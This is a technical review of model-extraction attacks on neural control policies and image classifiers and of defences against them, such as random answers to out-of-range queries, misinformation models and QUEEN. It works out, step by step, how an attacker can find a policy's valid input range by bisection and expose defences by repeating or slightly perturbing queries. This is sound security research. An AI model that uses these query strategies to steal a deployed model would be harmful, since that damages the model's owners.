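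The discriminator can move the estimate outwards only if a batch contains a reasonable number of both valid and invalid queries. If nearly every answer is random, nearly every state is equally hard to imitate. The weights still differ, but they depend on which random action the policy returned, not on the state, so they give the search no consistent direction.

The estimate would then drift because of sampling error. With standard deviations near 1, each round uses 100,000 queries, so 49 million queries allow about 490 rounds. In one round, sampling error typically changes a component's estimated variance by about 0.45%. Over 490 rounds, independent changes of this size add up to about 10%, and the mean drifts by about 0.07 standard deviations. Uneven weights would make both figures somewhat larger.

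Drift on this scale could plausibly change the divergence by several percent. HalfCheetah is especially sensitive because much of its starting divergence seems to come from components whose estimated standard deviations are far too small. When these components dominate the divergence, a 4% fall in their estimated standard deviations raises it by about 9%.

The evaluator would be of little help here. If almost all the answers are random in every round, the loss is always close to 1/6, and small chance differences determine which estimate the attacker keeps. The published averages don't show whether this happened or the defence actively misled the search. A plot of the estimated means and standard deviations from round to round would help to show which happened.

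### What happens to the final copy

Finally, the attacker trains a new copy on the answers from the chosen round and from at least one million further queries. Under the illustrative Hopper ranges above, if the attacker's estimate were close to the first guess, at most about 30,000 of the 1.1 million answers would be genuine. The attacker cannot tell from a single answer whether it is genuine or random.

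The random answers outnumber the genuine ones by more than 30 to 1, and the best prediction for a random answer is zero torque. The copy could in principle still learn from the genuine answers, since they all come from one region of the state space. But training stops after 20 passes through the data without an improvement in validation loss, which could happen early when most labels are unpredictable. A copy that mostly outputs values near zero would leave the robot limp, which fits the very low return ratios.

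### How far the experiment goes

The defence's effect is unlikely to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, where the undefended attack was weakest, the return ratio fell by 43 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs in the separate five-seed experiment was 12 points. All three defended copies also performed close to the level of an untrained network.

The defence table, however, gives no spread for its results. Its undefended HalfCheetah figure of 47% is well below the five-seed average of 64%, which suggests that the table comes from different runs, or possibly one run per task. An owner would want to know how often attacks on the defended policy succeed, as well as their average result. If one attempt in 20 produced a good copy, a handful of runs could easily miss it.

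The choice of tasks probably favours the defence too. Zhuang and colleagues tested it only on the three MuJoCo robots, where the attacker's first guess was far from the true state distribution, so many of the early queries were probably out of range. The simulated Panda arms would have been a harder test, because a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 was already very close to their true state distribution. If every component of a 25-input arm had a valid range of three standard deviations on either side of the mean, about 93% of the first queries would receive genuine answers, and the defence would have little effect on the attacker's data.

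The simulations also test only one attack, which was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who expected random answers could at least stop treating a high loss as a good sign. The simulations also leave out simpler attacks, such as drawing every query from one wide, fixed Gaussian. Most of those queries would probably be out of range, so the defence should greatly weaken this attack, but this is untested.

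More importantly, the experiment didn't compare random actions with refusal (returning an error message) or clamping (returning the action for the nearest valid state). Both would also withhold the network's genuine output for an invalid state, and withholding it may account for part of the damage to the copy. The experiment therefore shows that random answers work much better than ordinary ones against Stealthy Imitation, but not that they work better than refusal or clamping.

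The table also reports only the attacker's results, not the defended policy's own return when it controls the robot. A robot in normal use that strays just outside its training range would receive a random action, so the claim that legitimate users lose nothing needs to be tested separately.

### Later work

Zhuang presents the same rule and the same results for the three robots in the Stealthy Imitation chapter of the dissertation, defended in February 2026. There, Zhuang calls the defence "a practical solution for practitioners" and encourages policy owners to use available defences such as this one. In the 2024 abstract, Zhuang and colleagues make the more restrained claim that the countermeasure "significantly diminishes the effectiveness of the attack". The simulations support that claim well. They did not test how the defence affects ordinary operation or how well it works against attackers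 who change their methods, and whether it is practical depends on both.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. Wu and colleagues discuss the paper as an attack in their October 2025 survey. Much of the missing evidence would be quick to collect. Each attack takes about two hours, so a small research group could compare the random-action rule with refusal and clamping, using many seeds, in a few days.

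## Analysis of what refusals and random answers reveal

Zhuang objects to refusals because they leak information about the valid range, and a short calculation confirms that the leak is large. It also shows that random actions leak almost as much to an attacker who sends each query twice, which the simulated attacker never did. The query counts below are calculations that no experiment has checked, except for figures credited to a source.

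### Finding the range from refusals

If the owner refuses invalid queries, an attacker learns from a single reply whether a query is valid. Suppose the attacker knows one valid Hopper state with a torso angle of 0, and knows that the owner refuses an angle of 3 radians. The true limit is 0.2. The attacker leaves the other ten numbers alone and tries the halfway point, 1.5. The owner refuses, so the limit lies between 0 and 1.5. The owner also refuses 0.75 and 0.375, but the policy answers 0.1875. Each reply halves the interval that contains the limit, so after seven queries it is 1/128 of its original width.

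This procedure is called bisection. Hopper's box has 22 limits, so at 7 queries per limit the attacker needs 154 queries to find them all. Walker2D and HalfCheetah have 34 limits each, so each takes 238 queries. The simulated attacker had a budget of 50 million queries.

The 1% is a fraction of the width of the interval the attacker starts with. In the example, seven queries place the limit between 0.1875 and about 0.211, which is a rather wide range for a limit of 0.2. Three more queries narrow the range to about 1.5% of the limit. An attacker who doesn't know where the refusals start can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the owner refuses. The limit then lies between the last two values, and seven more queries find it to within 1% of its value. For a limit near 1,000, the whole search takes 18 queries.

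In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) explain why this takes so few queries. They treat model extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. If the learner can make up any example, its queries are called membership queries. Their simplest case is finding a single threshold on a line. With random examples, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. With bisection, it is proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is on the order of 100 random examples, compared with seven chosen by bisection.

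A box is defined by two thresholds for each component, and no other series of yes-or-no questions could find them much faster than bisection. If each of Hopper's 22 limits could be in any of 100 positions, there are 100²² possible boxes. A yes-or-no reply is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining boxes, so an attacker needs at least 147 replies to be sure of identifying the right one.

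### Finding a valid state to start from

Bisection only works if the attacker already has a valid state, which can be much harder to find than the limits because a plain refusal doesn't show which components were out of range. If each component of a random query has a 25% chance of being in range, an attacker would need about 4 million tries to find a valid state with 11 components and about 17 billion to find one with 17. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note a similar difficulty in active learning, where some algorithms need a few labelled examples to start and may do badly if they have to generate these at random.

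A refusal that lists the out-of-range components would remove this protection, because the attacker could keep the values that are in range and redraw only the others. If each component again has a 25% chance of landing in range, this would take about 11 tries for Hopper.

The three simulated robots are also easier targets than these figures suggest. Their tasks come from Gymnasium, a public library of simulated environments. HalfCheetah starts every episode with all 17 numbers close to zero, so the training range includes zero for every component, and a query of 17 zeros is valid. Hopper and Walker2D also start near zero, except for the height of the torso, which is about 1.25 metres.

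An attacker who doesn't know which component is the height can set all the others to zero and try a series of values in each component in turn. Positive and negative powers of two from about 1/1,000 to 1,000 in size give 42 values per component, or at most 462 tries for Hopper. One of these will succeed if the valid heights include 1 metre.

Rescaling the inputs makes it even easier for an attacker to find a first valid query. If the engineers shift each sensor reading so that its average in training is zero, then zero must lie between the smallest and largest training values, so the attacker's first guess would probably be valid.

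A machine is better protected if several components of its state never come near zero. With two such components in an 11-number state, the same method needs up to about 97,000 tries, and with three it needs about 12 million. A boiler controller that reads several pressures and temperatures in their raw units might have this protection, at least until someone works out what the numbers mean.

### From the range to a copy

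An attacker who knows only the box still has to find the state distribution, but can keep every query inside the box, where the policy always gives its genuine action. The attack can then proceed as if the policy had no defence.

The attacker can also make a better first guess. A simple one is a Gaussian centred on the middle of each interval, with the standard deviation of a uniform distribution over that interval (its width divided by √12). If a component's real values are normally distributed around the middle of an interval ten of their standard deviations wide, this guess has a KL divergence of about 0.62 per component, compared with 0.51 at the end of the attack on Hopper without the defence.

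Even a much wider interval would help an attacker against HalfCheetah. If the interval were 100 standard deviations wide and the real average lay at its edge, the divergence would be about 4.4, slightly better than the 4.74 that the attack on the undefended policy reached after 50 million queries.

These figures slightly overstate how good wide guesses are, because they measure divergence per component, and the share of queries that fall near the real average in every component shrinks quickly as the number of components grows. In the first example, only about one query in a million would be within one standard deviation of the real average in all 11 components of a Hopper state. The attacker would still have to narrow the guess, presumably with the same search that Stealthy Imitation uses.

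### Asking twice

An attacker can't tell from one reply whether an action is random, but can usually tell by repeating the query. The victim policies in the simulations are deterministic, so a valid state gets the same action every time, while an out-of-range state gets a new random action each time.

Two random draws almost never agree. If the interface rounded its actions to two decimal places, each component would have about 200 possible values, and two random Hopper actions would match about once in 8 million pairs. The range test now takes two queries instead of one, so finding Hopper's 22 limits takes 308 queries and finding 34 limits takes 476. Finding a valid Hopper state by the method above takes at most 924 queries instead of 462. Once the attacker knows the box, they no longer need to repeat queries.

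Slight noise in the connection would not hide the difference between genuine and random actions. Two random draws differ by 0.67 per component on average, and all three components of a Hopper action agree to within 0.1 in only about 1 in 1,000 pairs. The attacker can treat any pair of actions that nearly match as genuine and repeat the query when in doubt.

Random answers have one advantage over refusals. An attacker who doesn't suspect the defence will train on them, whereas refusals would leave that attacker with fewer examples, all of them genuine. But the method is published, and an attacker who has read about it can avoid the contamination with a few hundred extra queries.

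### The improvements that Zhuang suggests

Zhuang expects attackers to look for the randomness by analysing the variance of the outputs, and suggests making the outputs vary by a similar amount inside and outside the range. For example, the owner could replace each out-of-range query with a random or fixed point inside the range and return the policy's action for that point. Zhuang reports no experiments with either version.

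Using a random point makes each reply look more natural, because the reply is an action that the policy really produces. But if the owner picks a new point every time, a repeated query still gets two different actions. A deterministic policy's genuine answers do not change when the attacker repeats a query, so only a repeatable false answer can match them. The range test still takes 308 queries for Hopper.

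Answering with the policy's action at a fixed point makes the answers repeatable, but every invalid query gets the same one. If an attacker receives (0.41, −0.87, 0.12) in reply to two unrelated queries, they can guess that this action marks an invalid state. They can then test whether any state is valid with a single query. The fixed answer therefore works like a refusal, and the attacker needs about 156 queries for Hopper.

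The fixed point may also help the original attack, which treats a high imitation loss as a sign of real states. Random actions disrupt this by keeping the loss outside the range at about 1/6 per action component. A constant is easy to imitate, so a fixed point would reduce that loss almost to zero. This would restore the contrast in loss that the attack depends on, perhaps making it stronger than with no defence. The search would still need at least a few valid queries in its early rounds, but an owner who used a fixed point could end up with less protection than random actions would give.

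### Clamping

Clamping, in which the policy answers for the nearest valid state, also produces flat answers. Unlike refusal, it lets an attacker study one component of the state without getting the others right.

In the Hopper example, the torso angle is valid from −0.2 to 0.2. The attacker sends one query with an angle of −3 and another with 3, keeping the other ten numbers the same. Clamping changes these angles to −0.2 and 0.2, and the policy returns actions A and B. Any angle below −0.2 also gives exactly A, any angle above 0.2 gives exactly B, and an angle between the limits normally gives a different action. The attacker can therefore find each limit by bisection. The other ten numbers can all be far out of range, since clamping moves them to valid values.

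For each component, this takes two reference queries and up to 14 more, or at most 176 queries in total for Hopper and 272 for each of the other two robots. The attacker does not need a valid state to start. The method fails where the action does not depend on the angle, for instance because every motor is already at full torque, but changing the other numbers will often solve this.

Clamping, like a fixed point, makes the policy simpler outside its range, so it may do little to stop the original search. Its main advantage is that it disrupts legitimate users less.

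### False answers that repeat

The owner can make random answers repeatable with a keyed function, a cryptographic procedure that combines the query with a secret key to produce numbers that look random. Nobody without the key can predict these numbers, but they are always the same for the same query, so sending a query twice reveals nothing new.

An attacker can still detect random answers by sending two slightly different queries, even when a keyed function generates those answers. The victim networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the state causes only a small change in the action. If the action changes by at most 100 units per radian, a step of 0.0001 radians changes it by at most 0.01. A keyed function gives unrelated answers to the two queries, which differ by 0.67 per component on average. The test takes two queries, as before.

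The owner could round the state before applying the key, so that neighbouring queries fall into the same cell and get the same answer. This replaces one clue with another, because a genuine action normally changes a little when the state does, while a false one would stay constant within each cell and jump at its edge.

To pass both tests, the false answers must be identical when a query is repeated and change gradually between neighbouring queries. A second neural network could provide them. The owner would send valid states to the real policy and everything else to this decoy. The defence would then be vulnerable at the edge of the box, where the answers switch from one network to the other. An attacker could go through the interval around each limit in 128 steps and look for a jump. This would take about 2,800 queries for Hopper and 4,400 for the larger robots, and it would work if the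 jump were clearly bigger than the usual change between neighbouring steps.

The owner can remove the jump by blending the two:

false action = π(c) + d × h(s)

Here s is the query, c is the nearest valid state, d is the distance between them and h is the decoy network. The owner would also have to keep the result between −1 and 1. At the edge of the box, d is zero, so the false action equals the real one. The slope still changes there, but that is harder to find and easier to confuse with the bends that a ReLU network already has.

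A smooth decoy seems the most promising of the repairs, but just outside the range its answers are nearly the same as the clamped ones, which gives the attacker some useful training data. The decoy also has to be difficult to imitate. If it is much simpler than the real policy, an attacker using the original attack will get back to the valid states by following the loss. Random actions are as hard to imitate as possible, but they are easy to recognise because they don't vary smoothly. A decoy has to give up some of that difficulty to stay hidden, and experiments are needed to find out how much it can give up.

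### Adding noise to valid answers

The owner could also add noise to the valid answers, so that two different replies to the same query would not prove that the query was out of range. But a random action has a standard deviation of 0.58 in each component, on a scale from −1 to 1, and adding that much noise to every command would make most controllers useless. With less noise, the attacker can distinguish random answers from valid ones because the random ones vary more.

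Noise also hurts the user more than the attacker. A robot needs a usable action at every step, but an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces a standard deviation of 0.58 to about 0.06. A genuine action well away from zero then stands out from random ones, whose average is close to zero.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers. Suppose a server gives the wrong one of two labels with a probability of at most ρ, where ρ is below one half for every input. An attacker who would need q queries without the noise can repeat each one and take the most common answer. The total number of queries is then

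8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ),

where δ sets the risk that noise will spoil the result. They also measured the cost of noise on simple linear classifiers. For a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, an attack needed 900 queries without noise. When the server gave the wrong label 40% of the time, a noise-tolerant attack needed 36,546. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

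Chandrasekaran and colleagues' proof applies to the range test because the test has only two outcomes, valid or invalid. They say that extending the proof to continuous outputs, such as a control policy's actions, does not seem straightforward. An owner might try to disguise refusals by refusing 10% of valid queries and answering 10% of invalid ones, with a fresh random choice each time. With q = 154 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 18,600 queries, a small part of a query budget of millions. The disguise also does substantial harm to the machine's operation, since it loses one command in ten.

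Their discussion of continuous outputs also shows that the savings from bisection don't extend to copying the policy inside the box. When a learner fits a continuous function to noisy data, choosing the queries well can reduce the error by a constant factor, but it doesn't make the error fall at a faster rate. Copying the policy inside the box may therefore still take millions of queries, even though bisection finds the edges in a few hundred.

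### Noise that depends on the query

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a defence should vary the amount of noise with the query. They tested a scheme by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which the server draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Near the boundary between the two classes, where an attacker learns most, the label is wrong about half the time, and taking a majority vote over repeated queries does not help.

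This scheme defeated their active-learning attacks but not a much simpler one, in which the attacker sent random points, multiplied each by its label of +1 or −1, and averaged the results. This average gives roughly the direction that separates the classes. The attack needed up to 10,000 queries to reach an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million to reach 0.001. They say a service may have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

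The random-action rule also varies its noise with the query, adding none inside the range and replacing the whole answer outside it. Repeating an out-of-range query will never recover the genuine action. But the rule protects only actions that the attacker has no use for, since the attacker just needs to know which states to leave out.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, vary the valid behaviour instead. They train a group of near-optimal policies whose combined behaviour is useless to someone who tries to clone it. For example, one policy might steer left around an obstacle and another right, and a copy trained on both could learn the average and drive straight into the obstacle.

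This reduces the user's performance far less than plain noise does, because every action comes from a good policy. Zhan and colleagues claim a guarantee against an outsider who watches the policies at work. An attacker who chooses the queries might ask about the same state many times, notice that the answers form separate groups, and try to copy just one. It is unclear whether the attacker could match the groups from one state to the next.

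### Detecting or limiting the queries

A defender who monitors queries can easily notice bisection, because the attacker changes one number in ever smaller steps and holds the rest fixed. Some defences for other kinds of model, called stateful defences, record past queries and flag new ones that are suspiciously similar. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect, given how it measures similarity, and relate these limits to its false positive rate. Their analysis covers query-based attacks on models in general but does not address the copying of control policies.

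The trade-off is probably unfavourable for a controller. A robot that stands still and sends 50 readings a second produces long runs of almost identical states. The attacker can also send the two halves of a repeat test hours apart, with ordinary queries in between.

Another check is to compare a batch of queries with real data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this for two active-learning attacks on three datasets each, and a statistical test could tell the attacker's queries from natural ones in every case. This check would catch some queries that the box lets through, such as impossible combinations of joint angles. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that legitimate users may also send unusual inputs.

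Owners can also limit the number of answers they give. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing AI models while their owners keep control, includes a proof that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. Another of its theorems caps the number of answers an owner can safely authorise. The cap rises with the complexity of the model and is inversely proportional to the square of the error at which a copy counts as a theft, so halving that error quadruples the cap.

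The theorem assumes independent random examples and leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no figure for Hopper. The principle still applies, because every correct answer to a valid query can be used as training data. But a cap on answers would have to be very low to protect the range, and a robot that requests 50 actions a second would use up 308 answers in about six seconds.

### The replies compared

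For each reply, the table gives the test above that needs the fewest queries. The counts are for finding every limit to within 1% of the starting interval. Except for clamping, they apply to an attacker who already has one valid state. The last column describes what happens to a legitimate user whose machine strays just outside the range.

| Reply to an invalid query | What it leaks | Queries for 22 limits | Queries for 34 limits | Cost to the user |
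|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | No sharp edge, but answers far outside are easier to imitate | No direct test | No direct test | The network's untested guess |
| Refusal | Whether the whole query is valid | 154 | 238 | No action, so the machine needs a fallback |
| Clamping | The limits of each component separately | 176 | 272 | The action for the nearest valid state |
| Fresh random action | Validity, when the attacker repeats a query | 308 | 476 | An arbitrary command |
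| Action for a fresh random valid state | Validity, when the attacker repeats a query | 308 | 476 | A command meant for another situation |
| Action for one fixed valid state | Validity, once the attacker recognises the action | About 156 | About 240 | The same command in every situation |
| Keyed random action | Validity, when the attacker changes a query slightly | 308 | 476 | An arbitrary command |
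| Decoy network | A jump at each limit | About 2,800 | About 4,400 | A wrong command that changes smoothly |
| Blended decoy | A change of slope, and nearly genuine answers close to the range | Not calculated | Not calculated | Close to clamping near the range, worse further out |
| Random action, with equally strong noise on valid answers | Validity, after about 100 repeats, where the genuine action is well away from zero | About 15,400 | About 23,800 | Very noisy commands at all times, even inside the range |

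## Experiments on image classifiers and with attackers who hold valid inputs

Image classifiers had a defence of this kind several years before controllers did. An attacker who wants to copy a dog-breed classifier rarely has the owner's training photographs and may send pictures of cats instead. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed giving wrong answers to such queries and correct answers to all others.

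### Wrong answers for unfamiliar images

A classifier returns a probability for each class, and the largest is a rough measure of its confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi recorded this largest probability for queries to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was mostly high for new photographs from the same collection and mostly low for the queries of two stealing attacks. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, therefore treats a query as an attack when the largest probability falls below a threshold τ. To separate the two kinds of query further, the owner also trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for images from an unrelated collection.

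The wrong answers come from a second network, the misinformation model. It trains on the owner's images with the loss −log(1 − g_y(x)), where g_y(x) is the probability that it gives to the correct class y. The loss approaches zero as this probability does, so the network learns to avoid the right answer. The user receives a mixture of the two networks' outputs:

reply = (1 − α) f(x) + α g(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(p − τ))).

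Here f is the real classifier and p is its largest probability for the image x. Because of the factor of 1,000, the reply substantially mixes genuine and false output only when p is within about half a percentage point of τ. If τ is 0.5, the reply is over 99% genuine at p = 0.505 and over 99% false at p = 0.495.

In tests on four image collections, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the copy's accuracy fell by up to 40% while the owner's fell by less than 0.5%. Stronger protection reduced the owner's accuracy further. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, an attacker limited to 50,000 general photographs got a copy that was right 14.3% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing. At that setting, the owner's classifier scored about 91%, down from 98.2% without the defence.

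An older defence called Prediction Poisoning left the copy at 63.6% for the same loss to the owner. It distorts every reply, but the distorted probabilities remain correlated with the true ones. On two of the collections, the copy still scored close to 50% even when the owner distorted the replies so much that the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore wanted false answers that were unrelated to the true ones. A random action meets that condition, but clamping often doesn't, because the action for the nearest valid state may resemble the network's own answer.

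### A learned detector and a range check

Unlike the range check, the detector evaluates the input as a whole, so it can catch an unusual picture even when every pixel is ordinary. But it makes mistakes in both directions, so a blurred photograph of a dog may get a wrong answer and a cat that looks like a terrier may get a genuine one. A range check set to the extremes of the training data never raises a false alarm on inputs within them. The detector's owner chooses τ, and under the formula above, a higher value catches more attacks but raises more false alarms (the paper's own description reverses this).

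The owner of a controller could not use the detector unchanged, because it relies on the classifier's probabilities. A controller returns torques, and a torque of 0.9 is a strong push whether or not the state is familiar. The owner would need a separate model of which states are normal, perhaps trained on logs of the machine.

The false answers also differ, because they come from an ordinary network, the misinformation model, which gives the same reply every time it receives the same query. An attacker therefore can't detect them by repeating a query. The model resembles the decoy network that might replace random actions in a controller. But the attacker has a different clue, since a genuine reply nearly always contains a probability above τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that an attacker could keep only the confident replies. They suggest adjusting the probabilities until both networks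 look equally confident, and argue that the attacker would still need far more queries because few would get genuine replies. They report no experiment on either point.

The argument about extra queries is stronger for images than for controllers. A short list of limits can't describe what photographs of dogs look like, so an attacker who can recognise a genuine reply still has to find images that produce one. For Hopper, 22 numbers define the box of valid states, and an attacker who has them can generate as many valid states as they want.

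### Falsifying typical queries, and repairing false answers

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) choose which queries to answer falsely in almost the opposite way. They argue that typical images are the most useful to a thief. A classifier's internal representations of the training photographs in one class form a cluster, and in a preliminary experiment, photographs near the middle of the clusters trained a better classifier than those at the edges.

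QUEEN reduces each cluster to two dimensions and draws a small disc around each query that lands near the middle. Once the discs cover a set share of the central area, roughly 20% in the main experiments, QUEEN starts to falsify replies to new queries there. It also distorts the replies to images outside the central area, but without changing the top-ranked class.

The owner designs the false replies near the middle to make the copy worse with each training step. The owner trains several stand-in copies and averages their outputs to guess what the thief's copy would predict. The reply is twice that guess minus the true answer. Suppose the true probability of "ship" is 0.9 and the copy's is 0.7, which the owner guesses correctly. The true answer would train the copy to raise its probability by 0.2. The false reply is 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, which trains the copy to lower it by 0.2.

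This rule would work badly for a controller. A working robot spends nearly all its time in typical states, so it would soon use up any allowance for them and start receiving false commands.

The QUEEN experiments are more useful here because they test attackers who try to repair false answers. The simplest repair is to ignore the probabilities and keep only the top class. In D-DAE, a more elaborate attack, the attacker trains several classifiers and applies known defences to them, then trains one network to recognise which defence the owner is using and another to turn distorted answers back into clean ones. D-DAE+ is an improved version of this attack, and pBayes estimates the true answer statistically from the distorted one.

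The table gives the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attackers sent natural images, with a budget of 50,000 queries.

| What the attacker does with the answers | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them as they are | 87.4% | 83.2% | 10.0% |
| Keeps only the top class | 83.8% | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| D-DAE | 87.4% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| D-DAE+ | 87.4% | 84.5% | 50.2% |
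| pBayes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| *Accuracy of the owner's classifier* | 92.7% | 90.2% | 90.0% |

With the QUEEN defense in place, a naive attacker's copy did no better than guessing among ten classes. An attacker who kept only the top class from each answer got a copy that was right 81% of the time, and the pBayes attack did slightly better. Against the best attack in each column of the results table, QUEEN lowered the copy's accuracy by about three percentage points and the accuracy of the owner's own classifier by nearly as much.

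Adaptive Misinformation did much worse here than in its original tests, even against the naive attacker. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.3 to limit the owner's loss of accuracy. A ten-class network rarely gives its first choice a probability below 0.3, so most of the attacker's queries probably received genuine answers. The original results may depend on a higher threshold than an owner would accept.

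Attackers can repair distorted answers because those answers still contain information about the true ones. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a lower bound on the attacker's error. The bound rises with how uncertain the attacker remains about the true answer after seeing the false one. Random actions keep that uncertainty high because they contain no information about the true actions, but an attacker who queries only valid states receives the true actions and has nothing to repair.

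### Defending without identifying attackers

Adaptive Misinformation would fail against an attacker whose images resemble legitimate users' images. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that this case is becoming more common, because companies train large models on broad public data and attackers can collect similar data. Their defence treats all users the same.

The owner replaces the original classifier with a new one that is meant to be accurate but hard to copy. During training, the owner also trains a simulated copy, and adjusts the new classifier d to minimise

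average of L(original(x), d(x)) over the training images − λ × average of L(copy(x), d(x)) over altered training images,

where L measures how much two outputs differ. The first part rewards agreement with the original. The second rewards disagreement with the copy, and λ sets the balance. Random crops, flips, distortions and colour changes produce the altered images, which stand in for an attacker's unknown queries. The two networks take turns: the copy trains to match the new classifier, and then the new classifier moves away from it.

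The owner does this with three networks of different designs and returns the average of their probabilities. In separate tests on single networks, copies were most accurate when they had the same design as the original, so a mixture of designs should be harder to copy.

The next table shows the results for one design of copy, a small residual network.

| Images | What the attacker sees | Queries | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, MISLEADER |
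|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All probabilities | 20 million | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top class only | 8 million | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | All probabilities | 200 million | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top class only | 10 million | 72.6% | 55.8% |

The accuracy of the owner's model rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining several networks.

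The large reductions apply to attackers who train on the full probabilities. An attacker could switch to the attack that uses only the top class, and would then lose about 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with the best attack on the undefended classifier. That is still a considerably larger loss than QUEEN caused for its best attacker, although the attacks and settings differ.

These figures are also weak evidence about attackers who have realistic images, because both attacks use a network to generate their queries. Cheng and colleagues tested an attacker who sent natural images similar to the training data, and report that MISLEADER beat the other defences by more than 5% in many cases. They also prove an upper bound on how much worse a copy trained on generated images can do on real ones. The bound allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one.

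The method relies on the owner being able to change a classifier's probabilities a good deal without changing the top class, which is all that many users need. Controllers mostly lack this freedom, because every number they return is part of the command. A controller's owner could still choose among several good actions, as Zhan and colleagues do with their groups of policies, but each change alters what the machine does.

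### Attackers who watch a controller at work

An attacker copying an image classifier has to find realistic images, but one copying a control policy may only have to watch the machine, which produces valid states whenever it runs. Several attacks on controllers start from such observations.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, gave the attacker a recording of the victim's states, actions and rewards, together with a replica of its environment. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The attacker first trained a copy of the victim on the recording, then continued training it by trial and error in the replica.

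The copies were not trained long enough to be optimal controllers, but they were already useful for sabotage. Behzadan and Hsu counted how often a small change to a state that misled the copy also misled the victim. For a victim trained by deep Q-learning, a copy made from 5,000 recorded steps produced about 175 successes per 500-step episode, and one made from 1,000 steps produced about three. For another victim, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for about 75 successes. In a second experiment, an attacker who used the copy to decide when to interfere lowered the victims' scores by at least 477 points out of a possible 500, with only 6 to 11 interventions per episode on average. That result is less realistic because it assumes that every intervention makes the victim take the action the attacker wants.

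*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020, a different team from the one behind QUEEN) describes an attack that aims to match the victim's performance. The attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and see its states and actions, but cannot choose the states. The attacker first identifies the algorithm that trained the victim, by training 50 policies with each of five algorithms and then training a network to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. On CartPole, the network was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

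The attacker then trains the copy by generative adversarial imitation learning, the method that inspired the discriminator in Stealthy Imitation. On CartPole, the copy often earned the same reward as the victim when it used the victim's algorithm, but rarely when it used a different one. Chen and colleagues report that their copies could reach 100% of the victim's performance and 97% fidelity to its behaviour.

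This attacker had two advantages. It could measure reward, so it could repeat the training until a copy scored as well as the victim. The Stealthy Imitation attacker has no environment and must guess which copy is good. This attacker also knew the victim's training algorithm, but that may matter only because the copy learned by reinforcement learning. Zhuang and colleagues copied policies by supervised learning without knowing how their owners had trained them.

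In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023) tried to recover the network's parameters themselves. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and has approximate models of the reward and of how the machine moves. Training usually stops where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the expected reward, so the attacker lists as candidates the parameter settings where the estimated slope of the reward is close to zero. The attacker then watches the controller and discards every candidate whose action differs from the controller's by more than a chosen tolerance.

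For a pendulum controller with 11 parameters, the first stage produced 2,047 candidates. After 150 observed steps, between 1 and 13 remained, averaging about four over 25 trials. In one trial, the better of the two remaining candidates stayed within 0.037 of the true action at every state that Sajid and colleagues sampled. On a second task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, about six of 9,136 candidates remained, but with a much looser tolerance of 0.55.

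A few seconds of observation can thus be enough for an attacker who already knows a lot about the machine. The method is unlikely to work on larger networks, because it starts by testing a grid of values for all the parameters together. Networks with layers of 256 units, like those in the Hopper experiments, have on the order of 100,000 parameters.

### Valid states get genuine answers

A range check would have changed these recordings little, if at all, because a trained machine in normal operation should rarely leave the range of its training states. An attacker who records the machine therefore gets nearly the same pairs of states and actions with or without the defence, and can train much the same copy. If 1% of the recorded states were outside the range, at most 1% of the recorded actions would be random.

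A recording also helps an attacker who can send queries. The attacker can take the smallest and largest recorded value of each component and draw all queries from the box between them. If every recorded state was valid, this box lies inside the owner's box, so every query gets a genuine answer. The attacker doesn't need to test for the edges of the range or recognise random actions. The recording also gives a much better estimate of the state distribution than the crude one that was enough to make good copies in the earlier simulations.

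To affect such an attacker, the owner has to change the policy's answers in normal states. Behzadan and Hsu propose one way to do this, which they call Constrained Randomization of Policy. The controller picks at random among the actions whose expected total reward falls short of the best by less than a set margin. If three actions promise 100, 99 and 80 points and the margin is 2, it picks one of the first two. (Their printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and would select the action worth 80.)

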